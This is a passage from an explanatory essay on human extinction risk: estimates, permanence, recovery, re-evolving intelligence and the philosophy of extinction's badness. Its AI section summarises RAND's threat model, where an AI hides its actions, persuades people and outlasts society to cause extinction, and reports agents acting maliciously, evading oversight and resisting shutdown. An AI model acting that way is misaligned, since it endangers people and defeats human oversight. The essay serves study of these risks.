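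Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues replied in 2022 that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored", so confidence about them may be premature. Kemp recalls in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that a 1988 conference declaration in Toronto had already ranked climate risks "second only to a global nuclear war".

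Damage to other species could also threaten people, who depend on insects to pollinate crops and on soil organisms to keep land fertile. But Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza argued in a 2018 survey of the research that civilisation would survive unless something extreme happened, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity.

A warmer and poorer world would be less able to deal with other disasters. Governments struggling to feed their people may be more likely to go to war and less able to contain an epidemic. Climate change could therefore weaken the defences at all three stages, even if something else killed the last survivors.

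### Artificial intelligence

People could use AI to make wars or engineered diseases more destructive. AI differs from the other threats mainly in that a sufficiently capable system might act on its own after humans had lost control of it. An asteroid doesn't look for people who are hiding from it, whereas a hostile AI could keep acting until nobody was left. (It might also take control and leave people alive.)

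RAND's team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then examined how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change to kill everyone. The team expected some people to survive nuclear weapons and ordinary global warming. It could not rule out extinction from an engineered pandemic or from a deliberate effort to heat the planet far more than carbon dioxide is likely to. The hypothesis therefore did not hold up completely, but Vermeer stresses in Scientific American that either scenario would be immensely difficult to carry out and could not happen by accident.

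The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed

An AI that could not keep its power stations running without people would fail to kill everyone even if that were its goal, because the stations would stop before it had found the last survivors.

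The first requirement is the most open to dispute. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's account, an AI might cause extinction without aiming to. A highly capable system whose goals differed from ours might change Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose, without concern for whether humans survived. Humans have wiped out many animals in the same way, by clearing forests for farmland. If this is right, RAND's list is too strict, although the AI would still need the physical power and the independence from humans that the list describes.

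Critics also object to the study's method. One reader of *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a forum post written in response to the study, said that the post needed a concrete example, and another said that it relied on unscientific assumptions. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether to insist on such an example. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the winning moves, so if an AI were far more capable than any human, our failure to think of a workable plan would be weak evidence that none exists. But greater intelligence won't help if there is no physically practical way to reach every last community. RAND's study is more useful as evidence about these physical limits than about methods that its team of three did not consider.

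Present AI systems probably could not do any of this. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), this year's International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, escaping oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted maliciously without human direction, in ways that resemble early versions of the feared behaviour. Those incidents are relevant to the first of the three stages but are much weaker evidence about the third, because killing every isolated community on Earth is far harder than misbehaving on a computer network.

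### Technologies still to come, and disasters in combination

Some physicists have considered whether a particle collider experiment could destroy the planet. If it could, the three stages would happen almost at once, and no island or bunker would help. Published estimates of the risk from one American collider ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million. Particles from space regularly collide at much higher energies without harm, which is good evidence that the danger is not real. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies that nobody has developed yet may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction.

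A combination of disasters might also kill everyone, even if none of them could alone. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit a world already under stress from a flood basalt eruption in what is now India. A nuclear war could leave governments too weak to stop an epidemic or deflect an asteroid, and the survivors of one famine would have less food stored for the next. A shock that weakens both response and resilience makes the two more likely to fail together, so multiplying the three stages' failure rates from normal times would underestimate the probability of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh nevertheless considers total extinction "a very high bar", even for a combination of threats.

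### Too few births

Humanity could also disappear without a disaster. To keep a population steady, women need to have an average of about 2.1 children. The figure is above two because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys than girls are born. If women have an average of 1.6 children, each generation is 1.6 / 2.1 = 0.76 times the size of the one before. Starting from 8.3 billion, the population after *n* generations is 8.3 billion × 0.76^*n*, which falls below 1,000 after about 59 generations.

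The table repeats the sum for a higher and a lower birth rate, with 30 years to a generation.

| Children per woman | Change per generation | Generations until fewer than 1,000 people remain | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −5% | 327 | about 9,800 |
| 1.6 | −24% | 59 | about 1,800 |
| 1.2 | −43% | 29 | about 900 |

Even in the last row, people would have nine centuries to notice the problem and act. No other route to extinction gives so much warning. The last survivors might also be healthy and well fed, and the population would die out only if they too had very few children or if it became too small to withstand bad luck.

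The calculation assumes that the average stays the same for centuries. There is good reason to doubt this, because some communities have many more children than others, and their share of the population grows. Suppose that 1% of people belong to groups whose women have three children each, that other women average 1.6, and that all children follow their parents' example. The world's population falls for about seven generations, to a little over 2 billion, and then starts to rise. By the eighth generation, the high-fertility groups are the majority.

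This example has its own weakness, because many children of large families choose small ones. If enough of them always do, the high-fertility groups will shrink too. Birth rates could also change because of new policies, cheaper housing, religious revivals or better fertility treatment, and nobody can forecast any of these for a thousand years. Widespread infertility would be more worrying, since people could not reverse it by changing their minds. Some researchers have linked certain pollutants to declining fertility, but ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it premature to treat them as an extinction threat.

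### What the estimates are

Ord's estimate is probably the most widely quoted. In *The Precipice* he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. That includes a permanent collapse or tyranny as well as extinction, so his figure for extinction alone must be lower. He assigned about one in ten to AI whose goals conflict with ours and one in 30 to engineered pandemics, which leaves roughly one in 30 for everything else. These are his personal judgments, and he says they are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude". In an informal 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, experts gave a similar figure of 19% for extinction by 2100.

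A 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced much lower estimates. The participants were 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the superforecasters gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI specialists gave 3%.

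The *Lancet* commission reused these figures in October 2026, so its numbers are not independent support for the tournament's results. The forecasters had made these estimates four years earlier, before most of the recent progress in AI. The commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes off its list because it thought them too unlikely to matter before 2100.

Its main measure also makes extinction look comparable to ordinary health problems. The commission counts the years of healthy life that people could lose to each threat by 2100, and CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports a figure of about 10.4 billion for malicious AI, roughly the same as for obesity. Because the count stops in 2100, it leaves out everyone who would have lived later, and many philosophers think the loss of those future lives would be most of the loss from extinction.

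People who build AI have given higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned the same day and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". In a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome.

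| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019 | Extinction from natural causes | Per century | Probably below 1 in 870 |
| Expert survey, 2008 | Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next 100 years | About 1 in 6 |
| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.4% |
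| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

People disagree less than they seem to, because they are estimating different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, which could include many outcomes in which people survive. The estimates from Ord and from the AI researchers in the large survey also cover more than extinction.

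The estimates also cover different periods. Anderson notes that Hubinger's figure for one decade is more than three times the 3% that the tournament's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century. Spread evenly to 2100, that 3% is about 0.4% per decade, so Hubinger's figure is about 25 times as high. The specialists may not have expected the risk to be spread evenly, but no plausible adjustment would make the two estimates agree.

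Estimates also depend on who is asked. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible is unlikely to spend a career studying it, so a survey of specialists will tend to include the more worried. But specialists also know more about the technology, and a superforecaster who relies on how rarely predictions of doom have come true may miss a new kind of danger. CNN reports that the commission found "wide divergence" among forecasters on AI.

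Forecasters can usually improve by checking their predictions against what happened, but nobody can do this for extinction. If people are still alive in 2100, that will be consistent with a risk of either 0.4% or 19%, and if they are not, nobody will be left to check. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered within a few years, and they may be less accurate about extinction.

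ÓhÉigeartaigh says the numbers are weak because some of the events are so rare that there is little evidence about them, others have never happened, and combinations of threats are too complex to model with confidence. He thinks it is reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's figures. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. RAND's team doubted that such forecasts are much use to policymakers, and instead studied what an AI would need to cause human extinction. A person quoted by Axios said of people who give odds of doom from AI, "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

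Even a rough guess can be useful for comparing risks. The superforecasters' 0.4% is the lowest of the AI estimates here, but it is still more than three times the upper limit of 1 in 870 per century for all natural causes combined. Someone who trusts none of the exact figures could reasonably conclude that humans are more likely to die out through their own actions than through an asteroid or a volcano. The evidence so far can't settle whether the chance is nearer to one in 250 or one in ten.

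## Why extinction is permanent when other bad states may end

How much extinction matters depends partly on how long it would last, whether its chance this century is one in 250 or one in ten. To compare it with other bad outcomes, we can treat the future as a system that is always in one of a few states and may move to another each century. The chances in this table are invented.

| State this century | Free civilisation next century | Collapse next century | Tyranny next century | Extinction next century |
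|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free civilisation | 98% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Collapse | 9% | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| Tyranny | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With these chances, a collapse lasts 1 / 0.1 = 10 centuries on average, and a tyranny lasts 1 / 0.01 = 100 centuries. The chance of leaving extinction is zero, so mathematicians would call it an absorbing state.

Extinction fits this definition better than other bad states do because those states still contain people who might change them. Survivors of a collapse can rebuild, and the subjects of a tyranny can revolt or outlive their ruler. After extinction, nobody is left to start again. If the chances of moving between states stay fixed, as in the table, humanity is also certain to die out eventually, because every other state can lead to extinction and humanity can't return from extinction to any of them.

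Suppose that humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, or 10 million centuries. A tyranny with a 1% chance of ending each century would last 100 centuries on average, or 1/100,000 of that time, while extinction now would take up all of it. For the tyranny to be as great a loss, each year of it would have to be 100,000 times as bad as a year without humans.

### Recovery from collapse

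Civilisations have often recovered from regional collapses. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost the ability to write for about four centuries. Rome's population fell from perhaps a million under the early emperors to a few tens of thousands in the early Middle Ages, and did not reach a million again until the twentieth century.

These recoveries had outside help, which would not be available after a worldwide collapse. The Greeks, for example, adapted their new alphabet from the Phoenicians. But people have also built civilisations without outside help, which is more relevant here. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, and writing in at least three. Industry is a harder case because the Industrial Revolution started only once, in Britain. Other countries could then copy it, so we don't know whether they could have industrialised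 alone. Survivors of a future collapse would find less coal and oil near the surface than the first industrialists did, though they would have scrap metal and perhaps books.

Even a recovery that took 100,000 years, about half as long as our species has existed, would use up only 1/10,000 of a billion years. The greater danger is that the survivors would die out before they recovered. If they faced a natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, the upper limit from the previous section, their chance of lasting 100,000 years would be (1 − 1/87,000)^100,000, or about 32%. The true natural risk may be far lower, but a small, poor population might be more vulnerable than early humans were.

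### What could make a tyranny last

No past tyranny has come close to lasting 10,000 years. Nazi rule in Germany lasted 12 years and Communist rule in Russia lasted 74. But these regimes had foreign rivals and mortal leaders, and a future one might have neither.

In 2008 work on totalitarianism that Greaves and MacAskill cite, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes are vulnerable when a leader dies and when their people can see that life is better abroad. A world government would remove the second weakness because there would be no other countries for people to compare with their own. Even now, a regime can survive its leader's death, as North Korea's ruling family has handed power down twice.

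Greaves and MacAskill describe how artificial intelligence might completely solve the problem of succession. They imagine that an authoritarian country is the first to develop AI far more capable than humans and uses it to dominate the world. An AI police force prevents rebellions, and an AI army makes a coup impossible. Before the leader dies, he hands power to an AI that shares his goals, perhaps because he programmed them in or it learned them from his speech and behaviour. The AI could even be a digital copy of his mind. It would not age and could copy itself, so they think its rule could last as long as civilisation.

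That would remove the ways earlier tyrannies ended, but it might create new ones. The AI might misunderstand the leader's goals or change them over time, and its copies might come into conflict. Nobody has kept an AI system following one set of goals for even a century, so a claim about millions of years is highly speculative.

Still, even a small chance of permanence greatly increases the tyranny's expected length. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the tyranny is the kind that lasts 100 centuries on average and a 1% chance that it lasts for all 10 million. Its expected length is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000,000, or about 100,000 centuries. That is 1% of the future, and a thousand times the expected length without the chance of permanence. An unbreakable tyranny would still not be an absorbing state, because its subjects could die out, but it would take up as much of humanity's future as extinction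 would, so duration alone could not show which was worse.

### Could intelligence evolve again?

*Homo sapiens* will almost certainly not evolve again, but another animal might become as intelligent as humans and build a civilisation. Humans would still be extinct on the biological definition, but the loss would have been temporary on Greaves's second definition, which refers to intelligent, sentient life from Earth.

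A new intelligent species would have limited time to evolve, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) assumes that Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. The paper gives reasons to think that may not be enough time, even though only 66 million years separate the last dinosaurs from us.

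In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On Earth it took about four billion years, which is most of the time the planet will be habitable. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if the usual time matched the lifetime of a star, because unrelated processes determine the two. The remaining possibility is that intelligence usually takes much longer. If he is right, most planets run out of time, and on the few where intelligence does evolve, it tends to appear late.

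Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turn this argument into a statistical model. They assume that intelligence requires four transitions in a fixed order: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence itself. They also assume that each transition, once possible, has a constant chance of happening in any period. They start by treating every order of magnitude for the average wait, from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, as equally likely, and then update on the dates in the fossil record. They also correct for the bias that arises because only planets where all four transitions happened in time have anyone to study fossils.

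In the versions with three or four transitions, about 99% of the probability falls on rates that give the whole sequence less than a 1% chance of finishing while Earth is habitable. But this result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The fossil dates are evidence against very short average waits, but they can't distinguish a long wait from an extremely long one. If the researchers cap the average wait at about 40 billion years in a version with three transitions, 10% of the probability falls on rates that give intelligence more than a 10% chance. They think this cap is unrealistically low. The result also weakens greatly if we should favour theories on which more observers exist, a controversial principle that the researchers set aside because it has strange consequences elsewhere.

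Most disasters that killed every human would leave complex cells, sex and probably many animals, so evolution would not have to start over. The model's result for the whole sequence therefore underestimates the chance of a second intelligent species. In another version of the model, intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land, about 340 million years ago. That version still puts over 60% of the probability on rates at which intelligent life has less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. But that figure includes the move onto land, which surviving land animals would not have to repeat.

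The next table shows how much depends on the average wait for the last step alone, assuming that a billion years remain and that the new civilisation, once it appears, lasts for the rest of that time.

| Average wait for a new intelligent species | Chance that one appears in time | Average share of the billion years with intelligent life |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 37% |
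| 10 billion years | 10% | 5% |
| 100 billion years | 1% | 0.5% |

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more optimistic explanation of the same history, in which humans evolved late because Earth's air took billions of years to become suitable. Oxygen has been reliably high enough for long-term human life for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. On this account, intelligence appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

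Mills and colleagues also question whether human intelligence is unique because it was hard to evolve. Crows and octopuses use tools, and several human-like species may have developed similar intelligence before humans drove them to extinction, although researchers still debate whether humans did this to the Neanderthals. Mills and colleagues call this pattern "pulling up the ladder". If it is correct, human extinction would remove the species that had been blocking others, though a hostile AI that had killed humanity might keep blocking them. They do not claim to have disproved Carter's model, and they expect oxygen to decline in the distant future, so Earth may become uninhabitable for large-brained animals before complex life ends.

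Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a middle position. He keeps Carter's idea of rare, difficult steps but allows for the hundreds of millions of years that Earth's environment took to respond to them. This reduces the likely number of hard steps from between three and six to two or three. His candidates include oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells. Plants and animals that survived human extinction would already benefit from both. If intelligence was not one of the hard steps, a second civilisation could be reasonably likely.

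The evidence therefore does not justify treating the end of intelligent life on Earth as a state that can never end. Nor does it clearly show whether the average wait for intelligent life to return is nearer to the first row of the table or beyond the last.

### What difference aliens would make

Aliens reduce the loss from human extinction only if they would use resources that humans would otherwise have used. For example, suppose humans would settle a group of stars if they survived, and aliens would settle the same stars 100 million years later if they found them empty. If the aliens' lives would be as good as ours, only the value of those 100 million years is lost. If humans would never have left the solar system, aliens settling other stars would not reduce the loss.

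This also assumes it doesn't matter who lives the good lives. Someone who wants humanity to survive out of kinship, as Finneron-Burns does, would not see the aliens as a replacement.

Nobody knows whether any aliens are close enough to matter. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites an analysis in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. If the final evolutionary step to intelligence is extremely hard, we should expect few aliens and no new intelligent species on Earth. But if the hardest step is the origin of life, aliens could be very rare even though intelligence could easily evolve again on Earth, where life already exists.

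### When later events cancel the difference

Suppose people prevent an extinction in 2100. Their success still makes a difference in the year 100,000 only if humanity has not died out from another cause by then, and if no other civilisation would have replaced it had they failed. Tarsney models both possibilities, calling a later catastrophe a negative nullifying event and the arrival of a replacement civilisation a positive one. After the first event of either kind, it no longer matters whether humanity survived in 2100.

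If such events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so the difference survival makes lasts 1/*r* years on average. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, it lasts an average of 10,000 years, as long as the tyranny with a 1% chance of ending each century.

Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. In the later version of the paper, one is public health work in poor countries, which produces 10,000 extra years of healthy life on average. The other is research to prevent an existential catastrophe. He assumes, very cautiously, that all of humanity working on this for the next thousand years could raise the chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 0.01 × 2 × 10^−12 = 2 × 10^−14.

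If humanity stays on Earth and continues to produce about 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the research is worth 6 billion × 2 × 10^−14 = 0.00012 years of healthy life for every year that the difference lasts. To match the 10,000 from public health, the difference must last about 83 million years, so *r* must be below about 0.000000012 per year. If a new intelligent species would take 66 million years to evolve on average, *r* would exceed this limit even if nothing else ever threatened humanity.

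The limit is much less strict if humanity settles other stars. The settled region is then a growing sphere, so its volume, and roughly its value, rises with the cube of time. Once this growth dominates, cutting *r* to a tenth makes survival about 10,000 times as valuable, because the difference lasts ten times as long and the civilisation becomes about a thousand times as large. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the later version, the research then does more good if *r* is below about 0.000135 per year. Even on Earth, the limit rises to about 0.006 if the money reduces the risk by one in ten billion and the future civilisation produces a hundred times as much value as today's.

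Tarsney thinks *r* is probably below 1 in 100 a year but could be almost zero. He doubts that replacements appear more often than once in a million years, so a rate much higher than that would have to come mainly from later catastrophes. If we average over all these possibilities, the tiny chance of a vast, long-lived civilisation dominates the result. In Thornley's example, the research is calculated to be more than a hundred billion times better than public health, largely because of a scenario with a probability of one in a trillion. People who distrust such gambles will find the result much less convincing.

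Besides extinction, the model could apply to lasting improvements in political institutions or moral values, according to a note in the journal version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023).

Later catastrophes also change the comparison between extinction and tyranny, because the figure of 1/100,000 assumed that humanity would otherwise last a billion years. If humanity instead has a 1% chance of dying out each century, whether or not it is free, it will last 100 centuries on average. A tyranny that starts now and has a 1% chance of falling each century will last about 50 centuries, or half of humanity's expected future, since either its fall or human extinction would end it.

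## Whether the absence of humans is bad beyond the deaths that cause it

How long the world stays without humans matters only if their absence is bad. If extinction is bad solely because of what happens to the people who die, the whole loss has occurred by the time the last of them is dead, and a billion empty years add nothing to it. The best-known argument that the absence is an enormous further loss comes from Derek Parfit, who asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare three outcomes:

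1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%

Almost everyone agrees that the 99% war is worse than peace and that the total war is worse still. Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, and if only deaths count, they are right. With today's 8.3 billion people, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion, and the total war would kill another 83 million.

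Parfit thought that the last 1% of deaths would make far more difference than the first 99%. The psychologist Schubert (2018) explained in a talk that the future that would be lost mattered most to Parfit. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, also holds that catastrophes that cause extinction differ in kind, not just in degree, from those that don't.

### What Parfit's claim depends on

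Parfit's claim needs several premises, at least when it rests on the value of future lives:

- The survivors of the 99% war would probably rebuild.
- Humanity would otherwise have a long future with a great many people in it.
- Their lives would be good on the whole.
- A good life counts for about as much if it is lived far in the future.
- It is a loss if good lives never happen, even though nobody is there to miss them.

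The future does not have to be very long for killing the last 1% of people to be a greater loss than killing the first 99%. Suppose the survivors of a war that kills 99% have a 90% chance of recovering and going on to the same future they would have had without the war, and count each missing life as equal to one death. The war then causes 8.2 billion deaths and, on average, the loss of a tenth of the future. Killing the survivors as well adds 83 million deaths and the loss of the other nine tenths. This second loss is greater if the future would contain more than about 10 billion lives, which is roughly how many people are born in 80 years at today's rate.

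Parfit's claim that the last 1% of deaths would make a "far greater" difference than the first 99% holds only if humanity would very likely recover from the 99% war. If the chance of recovery is 90%, the last 1% can never make more than nine times as much difference, however large the future is. If it is 50%, the last 1% can't make more difference than the first 99%, because the 99% war already removes half the expected future.

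Philosophers dispute the last premise most. In *A good exit*, Handfield gives a cautious version, which says it is better that a population exists than that it does not if everyone in it would be above some sufficiently high level of wellbeing. He thinks all credible theories that treat extra good lives as valuable share this claim.

### How other people answer Parfit's question

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about most people. Its studies had about 2,500 participants in all, drawn from the British public, the American public and students at Oxford. They changed "peace" to "no catastrophe", left out the nuclear war, and had the smaller catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible.

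Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Most people in every group ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and these participants then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted someone as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought going from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no deaths to 80% dead.

Each participant saw either the basic question or one of four variations. One variation was about zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the last, the utopia version, humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression if it survived. The students were given only the basic and utopia versions.

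| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right that most people would give more weight to the first 80%, but many of them changed their answer when the future sounded good. The reminder and the utopia both drew attention to the long term, so the gap between them, about 27 percentage points in both countries, is a rough measure of how much the quality of the future mattered. However, the utopia version also stated that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever if everyone died, and some participants may have been responding to that.

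Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims of a catastrophe and neglect what comes later. The zebra results support this, since people presumably feel less for zebras. The sterility results are less clear. In the American sample, the rise from 19% to 29% was not statistically significant, even though the catastrophe in this version killed no one.

They also suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they thought about it carefully, partly because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see it that way. That may be true, but telling people what to consider just before they answer may also push them towards an answer. Even with the reminder, about half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad.

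In a further study of people who had made reducing existential risk their top cause, most found extinction uniquely bad even without the prompt. In the basic version, 24 of 28 did, compared with 35 of 37 in the utopia version. People may choose this cause because they already hold that view, or they may come to hold it through their work.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. Yet when asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, participants averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint. Many people therefore seem to think extinction is bad without being sure of Parfit's last premise.

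More recent surveys found slightly less agreement that extinction is bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 about extinction within the next hundred years. Between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, 21% to 27% said neither good nor bad, and the rest said it would be good. On average, they thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died, only the last of which is about the people killed.

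### The further-loss view and the equivalence view

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) divides views about the ethics of extinction into three groups. On further-loss views, such as Parfit's, the absence of humans is itself bad, in addition to the deaths that cause it. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. The remaining views favour extinction.

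On an equivalence view, if deaths are the only harm, Parfit's total war is about 1% worse than a war that kills 99% of people, because it kills about 1% more people. Governments would still have more than enough reason to take the risk of extinction seriously, since a 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million deaths on average. The two views differ on how much more governments should do for the sake of people who would be born later, and on how bad extinction would be if nobody died early.

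The usual argument for an equivalence view is the person-affecting argument that people who never exist lose nothing. Further-loss theorists reply that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and much of the debate is about whether that is possible.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Whenever humanity ends, there will be a last generation whose hopes for the future come to nothing. Postponing extinction only moves that misfortune from one generation to another. Handfield quotes Lenman's conclusion that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when humanity ends. Lenman thinks we can still have good personal reasons to care. He compares our dismay at the thought of being the last generation to that of a couple who had counted on having children and then learn they can't.

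Lenman's argument works for the harms of being last, since each possible history contains them once. But a later extinction also adds the generations in between, and if their lives are good, a further-loss theorist will count them as a gain. The argument therefore persuades only people who already doubt that extra good lives make the world better.

Handfield adds that even reasons concerning particular people favour postponing extinction. If generation 300 would otherwise be the last, having a successor would spare it the misfortune of being last. Generation 301 would then be the last, but its members would be no worse off, because otherwise they would never have lived. The same reasoning applies to generation 301 and to each later one, so every last generation has a reason to postpone extinction, although none can postpone it forever.

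### Finneron-Burns on what makes extinction wrong

Finneron-Burns, who defined humanity partly by its culture and flourishing, asks instead why it would be wrong to cause or allow extinction. She answers using contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Roughly, it holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The objections have to come from individuals, so nobody can object that an act lowers the total happiness in the world.

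She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent a great many people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or early death.
- It would cause existing people psychological trauma.

Finneron-Burns accepts only pain, death and trauma as reasons against human extinction. She argues that people who are never born can't reject a principle, because they have no lives that it could make worse. She also argues that the end of civilisation doesn't in itself burden any particular person, although the thought of it may cause trauma, which she does count.

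Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to her and to Johann Frick, who has also argued that preventing happy people from being born is not part of what makes extinction wrong. Both arguments depend on the premise that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to be created. Beard and Kaczmarek see nothing in either theory that rules out such a claim. They draw on Parfit, who suggested that causing someone to exist can benefit them even if never existing would not have been worse for them.

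If possible people do have claims, however, every couple fails to meet an enormous number of them, one for each child they could have had but didn't. A contractualist who accepts these claims would have to explain why people do nothing wrong when they stop at two children.

### If everyone chose extinction

The views differ most clearly when extinction is painless and voluntary, as in the earlier case where everyone freely chooses to have no children. On the equivalence view, this extinction isn't bad, because nothing about the way it happens is bad. On Finneron-Burns's account, it isn't wrong either, because neither of the reasons she accepts against extinction applies. But if even one person still wanted children, that person might have an objection she does accept.

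Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous choice to end humanity would wrong someone. Earlier generations gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for the good of posterity, and humanity's end would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Someone who holds a person-affecting view could accept this because the people wronged did exist, but only if they also accept that the dead can be wronged. The argument also leaves open how serious the wrong is. A soldier who died for his grandchildren's freedom may have achieved what he wanted even if his descendants chose, two centuries later, to have no children.

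### Why miserable lives count if happy ones don't

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, examines a pair of judgments that many people find attractive. We ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, but we are free to choose whether to create people who would certainly have good ones. Philosophers call this the Asymmetry. It is hard to explain why a child's future misery is a reason not to have the child if the child's future happiness is not a reason to have it.

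The usual explanation is that a miserable person has a complaint against whoever created them, while a happy person who was never created doesn't exist to have one. Thomas shows that this explanation can lead to an implausible conclusion. In his example, Adam can live alone with a good life worth 10 units, or live equally well alongside Eve, Cain and Abel. Eve and Cain would also have good lives, but Abel's would be slightly bad, at −1. Abel would then have a complaint, whereas nobody would if Adam lived alone, so it seems that we ought not to create the other three.

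Adam stands for the people alive now, and the others stand for future generations. Any long future will contain at least some bad lives, so the same reasoning would imply that extinction is better than survival. Someone who began by thinking that extinction was no worse than the way it happened would end up obliged to cause it.

Thomas thinks we can solve this problem by using the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to act and reasons that only justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. The happiness of Eve and Cain can't require anyone to create them, but it may justify creating them despite Abel's complaint. We know such reasons from everyday life, where the danger to a stranger may justify risking your life to help without requiring you to.

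In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) defends the Asymmetry against two arguments by the philosopher Jeff McMahan and concludes that neither quite succeeds. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* includes material from a paper in which he argues that the Asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that we should stop having children. Even so, using Gert's distinction means conceding something to Parfit. If the happiness of possible people is important enough to outweigh Abel's misery, a defender of the Asymmetry has to explain why no amount of it could require us to let humanity continue.

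### When our choices change who will exist

Another problem for person-affecting views is that most large decisions affect who is born. A new energy policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so different children are born. Handfield estimates that after about a hundred years, perhaps no one alive would have existed under a different policy.

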